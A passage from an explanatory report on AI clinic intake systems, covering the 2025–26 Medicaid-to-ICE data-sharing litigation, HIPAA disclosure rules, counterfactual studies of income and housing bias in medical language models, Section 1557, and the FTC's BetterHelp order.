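However, South Korea compelled patients to answer and deliberately published the results. A patient who skips a question in an ordinary intake chat does not risk prison, and a clinic is supposed to keep the answers confidential. The Korean experience is therefore weak evidence of how often intake records will leak, but better evidence of how acquaintances might treat a patient if they saw the record.

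Clinics could separate places from patients, as the later notices did. If someone with measles has sat in a waiting room, the clinic can tell other patients the date and time without mentioning that person's age, job or family. An AI intake system could show a list of places with known outbreaks and ask whether the patient has been to any of them. It would record only "yes" or "no", and a clinician could ask which place if the answer affected the patient's care.

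## US Medicaid addresses and immigration enforcement

The states and a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), run Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. In June 2025, CMS began giving enrollees' data to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), mainly so that ICE could find out where immigrants lived. People had provided this data to get health coverage, much as patients give a clinic their address to get treatment, and the government later used it for another purpose. None of the data came from AI intake systems.

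### What applicants provided and what officials promised

Medicaid eligibility usually depends on income and household size, so applications include information about the patient's family. KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026), a brief from a health-policy research group, explains that states cannot require the immigration status of relatives who are not applying. A mother who applies only for her US-citizen child can leave her own status off the form, but she must still give the child's address, which is usually hers too.

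Undocumented immigrants cannot enrol in Medicaid, but the programme can pay hospitals for their emergency care. States report those payments to CMS, so a single emergency department visit can put someone in the federal database.

From 2013, ICE's policy was not to use this information for civil immigration enforcement. CMS told immigrant families on a government website, "We won't use any immigration status you share with us for immigration enforcement purposes." CMS's *Notice of Medicaid Information Sharing* (2025) quotes that promise and withdraws it.

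### The transfer and the lawsuit

Officials at HHS, the parent department of CMS, ordered the data transfer on 10 June 2025, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. KFF cites reports that the data covered millions of noncitizens in California, Illinois, Washington state and the District of Columbia. Twenty states sued on 1 July.

Eight days later, CMS and ICE signed an agreement giving selected ICE employees direct access to the national Medicaid database. It holds records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The data listed in the agreement were names, addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, sex, race, ethnicity, locality, Medicaid numbers and Social Security numbers. Another passage mentioned bank details, email addresses and IP addresses. KFF notes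 that the agreement did not restrict ICE to noncitizens' records.

Judge Vince Chhabria first ruled in August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He found that the agencies had probably acted unlawfully by dropping a long-standing promise without weighing the consequences. His order was to last until 14 days after they had weighed them. In September he extended it to Kentucky and Wisconsin, bringing the number of protected states to 22.

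The agencies then gave their reasons. ICE rescinded its 2013 policy in October, and on 21 November the U.S. Department of Justice notified the court in its *Notice of Completion of Decisionmaking Process by Defendants* (2025) that the August order would expire on 9 December. Chhabria kept the order in force into January while he considered the new policies. On 29 December he replaced it with a second order of the same title, which gave ICE some of what it wanted.

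| Date | What ICE could receive from the suing states' data | What the judge barred |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2025 | Nothing for immigration enforcement | Sharing any Medicaid data for that purpose, or using data ICE already had |
| 29 December 2025 | Citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID of people not lawfully residing in the US | All other details about those people, including health records, and everything about citizens and lawful permanent residents |
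| Late May 2026 | Nothing, during a temporary pause | All sharing for immigration enforcement |
| 3 September 2026 | Scope still in dispute for some groups | Data on people with valid, unexpired visas |

Leaving names out of the December list does not protect anyone, because a date of birth and a home address together almost always match only one person in a household (k = 1). ICE also told the states that it based its requests on removal cases it was already pursuing, so it would normally know the person's name and lack only the address.

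### The legal arguments

The government relies mainly on a 1952 statute that requires federal agencies to give immigration authorities, on request, any information in their records about the identity and location of noncitizens. CMS adds that the law already obliges immigrants to tell the authorities where they live. It gives "little to no weight" to people's reliance on the old promise, because it says ICE was free to drop that policy. It also dismisses the states' public-health concerns, because Congress created both the emergency coverage and ICE's right to the records.

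The states replied that ICE's power to ask for data does not authorize CMS to hand it over. They cited HIPAA, the Privacy Act and a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act. They read the Social Security Act rule as allowing a disclosure only if another federal law provides for it and a CMS regulation permits it.

Chhabria rejected these arguments as they applied to basic details. He wrote that if the states were right about the Social Security Act, CMS could defeat a command from Congress by never writing the regulation. The Privacy Act covers only citizens and lawful permanent residents, and HIPAA's rules allow disclosure for law enforcement. He called the agencies' explanations "hardly masterpieces" but found them adequate.

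The government's case is strongest for addresses, because immigrants have to report those anyway. They don't have to report diagnoses to ICE, and Chhabria wrote that he could hardly imagine a legitimate need for sensitive medical information. Neither the agencies' documents nor their lawyers made clear what else ICE might request, or whether it might request information about citizens, so he blocked everything beyond the five details.

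### How an old notice stops being true

People who enrolled in 2023 could read that CMS would use personal information only to run its health programmes. Two years later, ICE could ask for the addresses they had given. European law restricts such changes in use through the principle of purpose limitation. In the United States, the states' first victory depended on how the agencies had made the change, and the states lost much of what they had won once the agencies published their reasons.

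In a footnote to the August order, Chhabria doubted that CMS could ever have kept its promise against the wishes of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE. If he is right, the notice was unreliable from the beginning, because a law older than Medicaid let another department override it, and patients could not have learned this from the website.

New notices help only people who have not yet applied. In February, the Minnesota Department of Human Services (2026) told healthcare providers that legal developments had changed how the federal government might use Medicaid information. Providers can tell new patients about this before they decide whether to apply. Existing enrollees can leave the programme, but CMS will still have the addresses it already holds.

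### The January dataset and Palantir

The December order allowed CMS to share data only on people who were not lawfully in the country, but the database may have no way to identify them. In the version that researchers use, a single category covers everyone eligible only for emergency care, including both undocumented immigrants and green-card holders in the five-year waiting period for full coverage. KFF warned about this on 14 January 2026, while noting that CMS might have better data than researchers do. The order prohibited CMS from sharing any records if it could not separate the permitted ones from the rest.

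By then CMS had already sent ICE a file, on 7 January, with data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. State of California et al.'s *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) describes the states' two-month effort to find out what ICE had received. Government lawyers eventually told them that CMS had supplied data on people listed in the database as noncitizens, a much larger group than the order allowed. The lawyers also argued that having a green card does not establish that someone is lawfully present, because a holder can lose the right to stay after committing a crime. The states answered that such a person remains lawfully present until a final decision.

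ICE proposed filtering the file to keep only people with final removal orders. That would have brought the data it used closer to the order's terms, but ICE had to hold everyone's records before it could filter them.

At a hearing on 30 April, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Chhabria ordered a pause in late May, after officials admitted that the January sharing had gone beyond what was allowed. A separate file on refugees in Minnesota had included US citizens.

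ICE was supposed to delete the data it should not have received. According to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), the government admitted in July that CMS had mistakenly sent ICE the January file again while sharing data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the new copy, then searched more widely and found that about six users still had the original. An ICE official told the court that he knew of no other copies, but that it was technically difficult to confirm the search had found every version.

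On 16 July, the states revealed that the file had also gone to Palantir, a data-analysis company. Palantir runs ELITE, an app that shows ICE agents the addresses of noncitizens who may be subject to deportation. NHPR does not report that anyone loaded the file into ELITE or used it to make an arrest, and Palantir says it purged the data on the government's instructions. When the states asked for proof, officials replied that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat and that it had since been deleted. Deleting it from the chat would not remove any downloaded copies.

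Earlier in the year, government lawyers had assured the states that the Medicaid data was not in any system ICE officers used. That assurance covered ICE's enforcement databases but not a file attached to a chat. Intake transcripts could be exposed in the same way if a clinic controls access to its record system but not to the copies its staff email to one another.

On 3 September, Chhabria ruled that ICE could not have data on people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was sceptical about giving it data on people with Temporary Protected Status or DACA, two programmes that let certain immigrants stay temporarily. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he told the two sides to agree on the limits. Becker's does not mention whether the May pause was still in force. His orders have never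 covered the other 28 states or the District of Columbia, whose data was among the first that CMS sent.

### Whether immigrants avoid care

In a 2025 survey by KFF and the New York Times, 51% of immigrant adults were concerned that health officials or providers might share their information with immigration authorities. In the same survey, 14% reported that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration concerns. Among people who were probably undocumented, the figure was 48%.

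Even the 48% figure does not measure a fall in visits, because it relies on memory and one cautious relative is enough for a "yes". It also does not isolate the effect of data sharing, because the government had also ended the special protection of hospitals and clinics from immigration enforcement. Someone who stayed at home might have feared arrest at the clinic more than data sharing. The survey took place after the first transfers had been in the news but before CMS published its November notice.

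The states gave the court sworn statements from Medicaid officials and healthcare providers, who described immigrants leaving Medicaid and using less emergency and preventive care. These witnesses were close to the events but were supporting one side of the lawsuit. Chhabria found their evidence enough to show that irreparable harm was likely. In September 2026, a New York judge refused to block a different HHS plan to share aid recipients' information, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown such harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

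There is firmer evidence, based on census data, from an earlier dispute over the public-charge rule, under which using certain benefits could count against a green card application. A 2020 analysis by Randy Capps and colleagues found a steep decline in immigrant families' use of benefits, according to a court brief by the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group (NHeLP (2025)). Fear of being denied a green card is different from fear that an agency will pass on an address, and a family that gives up benefits may still go to the doctor. The analysis makes the states' prediction more plausible but doesn't show how many people have stopped seeking care since 2025.

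KFF does not report whether immigrants who see a doctor withhold information. A patient who hides a recent trip because it might reveal where she comes from would still count in its figures as having received care.

### Hospital questions in Florida and Texas

Florida and Texas require hospitals to ask patients directly about their immigration status. Florida's 2023 law applies to hospitals that accept Medicaid, and Texas hospitals began asking in November 2024 under an order from Governor Greg Abbott. Patients may decline to answer, and hospitals report totals to the state without patients' names. Florida's form must state that the answer will not affect care or lead to a report to immigration authorities.

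The totals are a poor guide to whether asking about immigration status keeps people away. If fewer patients report being in the country unlawfully, some may have stayed home and others may have declined to answer. A better study would compare the change in visits after the rule with the change in similar states that do not ask, and would look separately at areas where many immigrants live. It would still have to account for federal enforcement, which became much stricter soon after Texas hospitals began asking.

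Sending the state only totals protects patients better than a promise about how officials will use their names, because a state that never receives the names cannot pass them to ICE. The hospital may still have each patient's answer in its own files, though, and those files are open to legal demands.

### What an intake transcript would add

An AI intake system can collect information useful to ICE without asking about immigration status. If ICE were looking for the father-in-law of the nurse who visited Nigeria, her transcript would place him at her address, even though he was never a patient at the clinic.

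A patient who fills in an intake chat a few days before a visit gives a current address. The Medicaid data that researchers receive, by contrast, is almost two years old, and although CMS probably has newer records, it is unclear how much newer. The clinic also knows when the patient will be in its waiting room, and if she mentions night shifts, the transcript shows when she is likely to be at home.

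Travel and country of origin are less reliable clues to immigration status. Many people who visit parents in Nigeria are US citizens, so an officer who searched transcripts for foreign travel would find many people who are lawfully in the country. The reason for a trip can reveal more, because a patient may say that she came to the United States to claim asylum or has just left a refugee camp. A clinic could keep "in Nigeria until 3 May" for the doctor and leave out the rest.

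### What a clinic must hand over

The 1952 statute covers records held by federal departments and agencies. It would not cover a private clinic's transcripts, though it might cover those of a federal veterans' hospital. Medicaid claims normally contain billing codes, not transcripts, so most of what a patient tells an intake system would not enter the database that ICE has been using.

ICE can still approach the clinic itself. HIPAA allows some disclosures to law enforcement without the patient's permission, but it does not require a clinic to make them. Whether the clinic must comply depends on what the officer presents.

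| What ICE presents | Who issues it | What the clinic has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search warrant or court order for records | A judge | Obey it, but hand over only what it covers |
| Administrative subpoena | ICE | It may comply if HIPAA's conditions are met, or refuse until a court orders it to comply |
| Administrative arrest warrant | An immigration officer | It need not hand over records |
| Request in person or by phone | Nobody | It may refuse |

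HIPAA allows disclosure in response to an administrative subpoena only if the information is relevant, the request is specific and limited, and de-identified data would not do. A demand for one patient's address might meet these conditions, but it would be much harder to justify demanding the transcripts of everyone who mentioned Nigeria.

If officers make an informal request, HIPAA lets a clinic give them a few details, including an address and a date and place of birth, to help find a suspect, fugitive, witness or missing person. It is less clear whether those groups include someone ICE wants only for a civil immigration violation. State law may also forbid these disclosures.

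A federal statute that CMS cites prevents state and local bodies, including public hospitals, from forbidding their staff to tell DHS about a person's immigration status. The statute does not require staff to ask about immigration status, so a county hospital has a good reason to keep the question out of its intake system.

A clinic can truthfully promise patients that it will not give ICE their transcripts without a court order. It cannot promise this on Medicaid's behalf, and it can do so for its software vendor only if their contract requires the vendor to refuse ICE requests that lack a court order or refer them to the clinic.

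## Experiments on whether AI advice changes with a patient's job, income or housing

A patient's social history can affect their care even if the clinic never shares it. After an AI intake system records that someone is out of work or sleeping in a hostel, the same model or another may use the transcript to suggest a diagnosis, a test or a level of urgency. The PreA trial found that its chatbot saved time for both richer and poorer patients, but did not establish whether it suggested the same tests and treatments to both.

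### Changing one detail at a time

In a counterfactual test, researchers write a case, change one detail, such as "high income" to "low income", and leave every symptom and test result the same. They then compare the model's answers. Hospital records can't easily show whether such details change the advice, because poorer patients are often sicker, and differences in their care may reflect their illness.

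A model may answer the same question differently on a second try, so a changed answer does not prove that the changed patient detail caused it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an experiment that repeated identical prompts to a medical agent. The agent's decision changed in 8.7% of pairs overall, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned controlled drugs. If switching the patient's income changed 9% of that agent's answers, income might have had no effect. Changes that consistently favour richer patients would be better evidence of an effect, because random changes should not keep favouring one group.

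### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

The best-known of these tests, by Omar and colleagues, appeared in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an account from the researchers' own institution, they gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six per model for each version of a case:

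1,700,000 ÷ (9 × 1,000 × 32) ≈ 6

AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* describes how researchers compared AI models' advice on urgency, tests, treatment and mental-health assessment for patients with labels including race, income, housing status and gender identity. Half the cases were real and half were invented.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a 2026 review, summarises the results. The models directed patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often than the reference group. They recommended mental-health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. They were also more likely to recommend CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further tests for low-income patients. These patterns appeared in all nine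 models and remained after statistical correction for the large number of comparisons.

The models often treated homeless patients as more urgent, so they did not simply give disadvantaged patients less care. But an unnecessary mental-health assessment takes time, and a doctor who expects a psychiatric problem may overlook a physical one. The study also labelled its cases explicitly, whereas a patient in an intake chat is more likely to mention staying on a friend's sofa. A model might respond less strongly to that remark than to the word "unhoused", or might not connect the two.

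The newsletter AI-Rx describes a similar test of ten models on 1,000 cases of acute pain. The models gave low-income and unemployed patients higher risk scores and recommended opioids for them less often. They also rated homeless patients as likely to become addicted but recommended more or stronger opioids for them, so addiction risk cannot explain both patterns.

### The ERNIE Bot trials

Omar and colleagues gave their models finished cases. Si, Meng and colleagues tested a conversation, which is closer to an intake interview, in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (2025). Two people trained to act as patients consulted ERNIE Bot 3.5, a free chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, between December 2023 and April 2024. One played a patient with unstable angina and the other a patient with asthma, and both answered the chatbot's questions from a script.

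The researchers varied six details, each with two possible values: sex, age (55 or 65), official household registration, urban or rural home, household wealth and type of health insurance. They tried every combination with both illnesses, three times each:

2⁶ × 2 × 3 = 384 trials

ERNIE Bot requested an average of 3.26 tests for wealthier patients and 2.93 for poorer ones. It also prescribed about 19% more medicines for wealthier patients, an average of 4.45 compared with 3.73. Whether patients lived in a town or the countryside made no significant difference. Patients with more generous insurance received slightly more medicines, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the other details.

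The extra care did not make wealthier patients more likely to get the right diagnosis. ERNIE Bot requested at least one unnecessary test in 91.9% of all trials and prescribed at least one inappropriate medicine in 57.8%, so much of the extra care was probably unnecessary or inappropriate. Poorer patients were treated unequally, but they may have been no worse off medically in this experiment.

The difference by age is harder to dismiss. ERNIE Bot correctly diagnosed 82.3% of the 65-year-olds and 72.4% of the 55-year-olds, although both groups had the same illnesses and gave the same answers. Si and colleagues consider this reasonable because chronic illness becomes more common with age, but the chatbot still missed more of the younger patients' diagnoses.

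### Income and housing in newer tests

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that hospitals can run on their own computers. They asked the models to rate how urgently children needed emergency care on a five-level scale. The researchers added one line about the child's circumstances to each of 352 real visits. In the prompt, they told the models to ignore income, housing, insurance and similar details.

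Many models changed their ratings anyway. GPT-OSS-120B's rating stayed the same in only 43.2% of comparisons involving details about income, insurance, neighbourhood and housing, though this rose to 72.4% on a second set of textbook-style cases. The researchers ran each model without random sampling and dropped one that gave inconsistent answers, so randomness explains little of the change in ratings.

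With the model Qwen2.5-7B, adding "stable housing" and adding homelessness changed ratings in almost opposite directions. A simple count of changed ratings would have hidden this pattern, the most important one, and suggested equal treatment, because stable housing changed 18.8% of ratings and homelessness changed 18.2%.

| Detail added to the case | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
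| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Safe home | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Concerns about safety at home | 1.7% | 33.0% |

The difference in the last two rows, which concern the child's household, may be justified because a child who might be in danger at home may need to see someone sooner. Aljohani and colleagues accept that this detail can be medically relevant, but they accept income or housing as relevant only if the case states how it affects the child's condition.

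The researchers also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on emergency cases that nurses and other experts had rated. Adding homelessness to a case then changed only 4.3% of this version's ratings. It still responded to symptoms, and rated every child as more urgent when the added detail was an active seizure.

Young and Matthews describe another 2026 study, in which Jarrett and colleagues compared a model's emergency rankings with what had happened to the patients. Mentioning homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use changed the rankings in harmful ways, but mentioning insurance did not.

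### Occupation as a mark of status

In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) varied patients' jobs. In October 2025 they asked a GPT-5 chat model which of two patients should get a scarce resource, such as an earlier specialist appointment or a place in a home-monitoring programme. They told the model that both patients had the same need, outlook and expected benefit. They collected 30,618 choices.

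Two patients who differ in nothing that matters should each win half the time. A patient with a high-status job, such as a chief executive, banker, lawyer or surgeon, won only 30.5% of the time against a patient in hourly or service work. Major donors and friends of the hospital's leaders also lost more often, whereas people often favour wealthy and well-connected patients. But the model did not consistently favour the worse-off, since unemployed patients won slightly less often than those with hourly jobs.

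The setup probably exaggerates these effects. The model had to pick someone and could not suggest drawing lots or asking a doctor, so an irrelevant detail could serve as a tiebreaker. Even the order of presentation had a large effect, with the model choosing the first patient 76.6% of the time. The effect of occupation was strongest when patients competed for a financial support package, where a banker's job could reasonably suggest less need, but it also appeared in all six other scenarios.

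The experiment used these jobs to represent prestige, so it does not show whether a model uses job information well when the job exposes someone to dust or solvents. Neither Gandhi and Balas nor Aljohani and colleagues varied recent travel.

### Whether the effect has shrunk

Differences by race and sex appear to have shrunk, at least in simple tasks. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on short pain cases and found no difference that remained significant after correction across the whole study. The choice of model and settings had a much larger effect, with the same White male patients offered the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. *Demographic prompt cues*, a 2026 audit of dental X-ray assessments, also found small effects on urgency. Adding demographic details changed the urgency in 0.1% to 3.2% of comparisons with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the treatment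 plan in 2% to 9%.

The evidence does not support the same conclusion for income, housing and occupation. Young and Matthews did not test address, insurance or social history. The studies that did test such details used different models, cases and questions, and got conflicting results. Running the 1,000 cases from 2025 through current models, with the same labels, would give a clearer answer.

### A mason with a cough

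Some differences in advice are fair. A mason who cuts stone may breathe in silica dust, which can cause silicosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Suppose that, among people with a long-lasting cough, 1 in 1,000 office workers has silicosis, compared with 1 in 20 masons who have cut stone for decades. If a clinic recommends a chest scan whenever the chance of silicosis exceeds 1 in 100, it should recommend one for the mason but may not need to for the office worker.

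Suppose two masons have the same cough, years of dust exposure and smoking history, but one is poor. Each has a 1 in 20 chance of silicosis, so both should get the same recommendation. Once the record describes their dust exposure, income adds little information about the cause of the cough, even though people in dusty jobs often earn less.

A counterfactual test of this case would need four versions. Imagine that a model recommended scans at these rates:

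| Patient | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Mason | 90% | 60% |
| Office worker | 40% | 10% |

There is a medical reason for the 50-point difference between the two jobs, but not for the 30-point difference between incomes. The test cannot show that 50 points is the right size for the job difference. Training the model to give all four patients the same answer would remove the unfair income difference but could also make the model miss silicosis.

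The same detail can be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. A mason's job is a reason to check him for silicosis, but not to give him an earlier or later appointment than an equally ill lawyer. A label such as "unemployed" is less useful than a named occupation, because it could describe someone who cut stone for thirty years.

### When leaving out circumstances does harm

A clinic could hide income and housing from the model, but some patients would then get advice they cannot follow. A patient who lives in a car and has no refrigerator needs a medicine that keeps at room temperature. Someone who says "I use my inhaler every other day because it's expensive" needs a cheaper inhaler. If software deleted the mention of expense, the doctor might conclude that the drug was too weak and prescribe a stronger one.

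*Algorithmic fairness in AI-based fitness advice*, a 2026 study of exercise plans for people in richer and poorer counties, does not treat every difference between matched users as discrimination. In *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that medical accuracy may not be enough if plans differ in how they help families with cost and access. Si and colleagues suggest that a stated budget might guide a chatbot better than a general description of a patient as poor.

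These arguments are strongest for decisions about how to deliver care. They do not justify recommending fewer scans to poorer patients without telling them. If the poor mason needs a scan, the clinic should recommend it and help him with the cost, the transport or the day off work. He may still decline, but he will know that the clinic recommended it.

An AI intake system could follow the same order. The model would first suggest a diagnosis, urgency and tests from the symptoms and any relevant exposures. The doctor would then see the answers about money, housing and support at home, and use them to plan treatment. The system could also wait to ask about money until after the first step. Hiding these answers from the model would be more reliable than telling it to ignore them, since Aljohani and colleagues gave that instruction and the ratings still changed.

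Separating medical facts from details about housing or money will sometimes fail. Sleeping outdoors in winter can make an illness more dangerous, and a crowded hostel can expose someone to tuberculosis, so housing may belong in the first step for some patients. Patients may also mix the two kinds of information, as the patient with the expensive inhaler did in a single sentence. A clinician would need to check what the software had held back.

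Some ethical theories also give the worst-off patients priority for scarce services. A hospital could adopt that policy openly, and patients could challenge it. Gandhi and Balas object to a model applying such a preference when no one has chosen it or can review it.

### What Section 1557 covers

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health-reform law of 2010, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 HHS rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers algorithms used for screening, risk assessment, diagnosis and treatment, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*. It might not cover software that only transcribes a patient's answers, but it probably covers an AI intake system that suggests tests or ranks urgency.

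The rule protects six traits: race, colour, national origin, sex, age and disability. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a clinic must make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure any of these traits, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The ban on discriminatory tools took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

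These duties were still in the regulations in February 2026, but a federal court in Mississippi had struck down other provisions of the wider rule in October 2025. Those provisions had expanded the definition of sex discrimination, and HHS announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them, as LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* explains. The decision did not remove race, age or the other listed traits from the rule. It is uncertain how actively HHS will enforce the rest. In 2025 the American College of Radiology warned that new policy priorities and a reorganisation of the department had made HHS's intentions less clear.

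The rule does not list occupation, income or housing. If a US clinic used a chatbot that behaved like ERNIE Bot, the rule would cover the difference between older and younger patients but not between richer and poorer ones. A tool that recommended fewer scans for people on low incomes would not break the rule for that reason alone.

A patient might still have a claim if one of these details stood in for a protected trait. An address can indicate race in a segregated city, and someone may be out of work because of a disability. The patient would have to show that connection, which would be hard without access to the software. It is also unclear when a free-text transcript counts as an input that "measures" a protected trait. A form with a box for national origin does, but the nurse gave similar information when she mentioned visiting her mother in Nigeria.

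A clinic can check for the differences the rule leaves out even if no law requires it to. Before buying an AI intake system, it can ask the supplier to run the same cases with different incomes, homes and jobs, repeat each case several times, and have a doctor judge which differences in the advice make medical sense.

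## Consent under US law: the BetterHelp order and the lawsuits over AI recordings

Under US law, a clinic can collect and use almost everything in an intake interview for ordinary healthcare without the patient's permission. Permission matters more when a company uses the answers for advertising or when software records a conversation. In 2023, BetterHelp, an online counselling company, settled a federal case about advertising, and patients have since sued several hospital groups over AI that records medical visits.

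### What HIPAA allows without permission

HIPAA does not require consent to use patient information for treatment, payment or healthcare operations. Healthcare operations include quality reviews, staff training and audits, so a clinic could read a sample of intake chats to check whether the questions are sensible. The table applies the rules to the nurse who told an AI intake system about her trip to Nigeria, assuming her name is still on the transcript.

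| Use of the nurse's transcript | Her permission |
|---|---|
| Her doctor reads it before the visit | Not needed |
| The clinic sends relevant details to her insurer to support a claim | Not needed |
| A manager reads it to check the software's questions | Not needed |
| The software vendor stores it for the clinic | Not needed, but the vendor must sign a contract |
| Health officials ask for it while tracing an outbreak | Not needed |
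| Researchers study it | Usually a signed authorisation, though a review board can waive it |
| The clinic sells it, or gives it to a drug company for advertising | Signed authorisation |

When the clinic doesn't need permission, its main limit is the minimum necessary rule. The clinic must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the information the purpose requires. An insurer checking a claim for a malaria test may need to know that the nurse went to Nigeria, but not that her father-in-law lives with her.

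The rule's exception for treatment covers any information that a clinic sends to another provider treating the patient, or that such a provider requests. Inside the clinic, managers must still decide which staff need which information, but they may decide that doctors need the whole record. The exception exists because nobody can reliably predict which details a doctor will need.

The minimum necessary rule also doesn't limit what a clinic asks its patients. It covers requests for information only when they go to other providers, insurers or their contractors. An AI intake system could ask everyone with a sore throat about their employer and household, and the clinic would have to consider the rule only when it later used or shared the answers.

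A company that runs an intake system for a clinic is a business associate, HIPAA's term for a contractor that handles patient information on a provider's behalf. Its contract must state what it may do with the information and require it to protect it and report breaches. Any subcontractor, such as the company that supplies the language model, must accept the same limits. When the contract ends, the intake company must return or destroy the information if feasible.

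With narrow exceptions, the contract can't allow the vendor to do anything with the information that HIPAA forbids the clinic to do. But it can allow the vendor to de-identify transcripts and then train its models on them, because HIPAA doesn't apply to de-identified data.

### Health chatbots outside HIPAA

HIPAA applies to particular organisations, not to all health information. If the nurse tells her clinic's intake system about her fever and her trip, HIPAA protects her answers. If she types the same words into a symptom checker from an app store, the chat might look the same on her phone, but HIPAA usually doesn't protect it, because the company behind the app is neither her healthcare provider nor working for one.

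In *Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, Yener, Chen and colleagues (2025) audited 12 health chatbots available in the United States, including symptom checkers and therapy apps. They created a test account for each one, used the chatbot for at least 20 minutes and read its privacy policy.

| What the researchers found | Apps, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Showed a privacy policy at sign-up | 6 |
| Let users refuse data sharing at sign-up | 2 |
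| Asked to track users in other apps or on websites | 3 |
| Explained why they collected data | 11 |
| Stated how long they kept data | 5 |
| Let users download their health information | 3 |
| Mentioned complying with HIPAA | 1 |
| Explained what would happen after a data breach | 0 |

Only two of the apps asked for details such as a date of birth, gender or phone number at sign-up. The conversations could reveal more, and the mental-health apps asked for more detail than the others. Yener and colleagues point out that even "How are you feeling today?" can lead people to disclose all kinds of personal information. A user who checks only the sign-up form may underestimate what the company will learn.

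The audit covered what the companies told users and which controls they offered, not what happened on their servers. The sample was also small, with twelve apps drawn mostly from the top search results. The low figure for HIPAA doesn't necessarily indicate bad practice, because a company that HIPAA doesn't cover has no reason to mention it. Claiming to comply could mislead users into expecting protections they don't have.

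Users of these apps still have some legal protection. Most of the apps probably fall under the Health Breach Notification Rule, which requires companies to tell users if someone obtains their health data without permission. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces that rule and can also act against companies that deceive their customers. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 requires companies to get consent before collecting health data that they don't need for the service the customer requested. They need a separate signed authorisation to sell the data.

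### The BetterHelp case

BetterHelp connects people with counsellors by video, phone and text message. New customers first had to complete an intake questionnaire. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp asked whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts, took medication or had been in therapy before. Customers also gave their name, email address and date of birth. While they answered, BetterHelp assured them that the information would "stay private between you and your counselor".

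The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave customers' email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. It uploaded more than 7 million email addresses to Facebook, which matched over 4 million of them to Facebook users. BetterHelp could then show advertisements to those people, or ask Facebook to find others like them. It also used some customers' history of therapy to find similar people.

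BetterHelp had hashed the email addresses, converting each one into a string of characters that hides the original. This might have helped if a thief had stolen the list, but Facebook could still learn which of its users had used BetterHelp by hashing their addresses in the same way and looking for identical strings.

Being on BetterHelp's customer list suggested to an advertiser that a person had sought therapy, even without their questionnaire answers. BetterHelp also ran Pride Counseling for LGBTQ people and Faithful Counseling for Christians, so an email address from those services could also suggest a customer's sexuality or religion. Similarly, a clinic's intake system could reveal private information if an advertising company learned which patients had opened an HIV clinic's page.

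BetterHelp said that its advertising practices were standard in the industry and that it had never given advertisers customers' names or clinical data from therapy sessions. It settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the FTC's allegations were true.

The FTC finalised its order in July 2023. BetterHelp had to pay $7.8 million in refunds to people who had signed up and paid between August 2017 and the end of 2020. About 800,000 people were eligible, so an equal share would be:

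$7,800,000 ÷ 800,000 ≈ $9.75

That is less than the price of two days of the service. The restrictions on future conduct may matter more. BetterHelp must not share health information for advertising, even if a customer agrees. It also must not share other personal information to show advertisements to people who have already visited or used its services. It must limit how long it keeps data, run a privacy programme that an outside assessor checks, and ask the companies that received the data to delete it.

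BetterHelp needs affirmative express consent for many other disclosures. Customers must take a clear action to agree after learning what information the company will share, why, and with whom. The explanation must be separate from the privacy policy and terms of service, so a link at the bottom of the page would not be enough.

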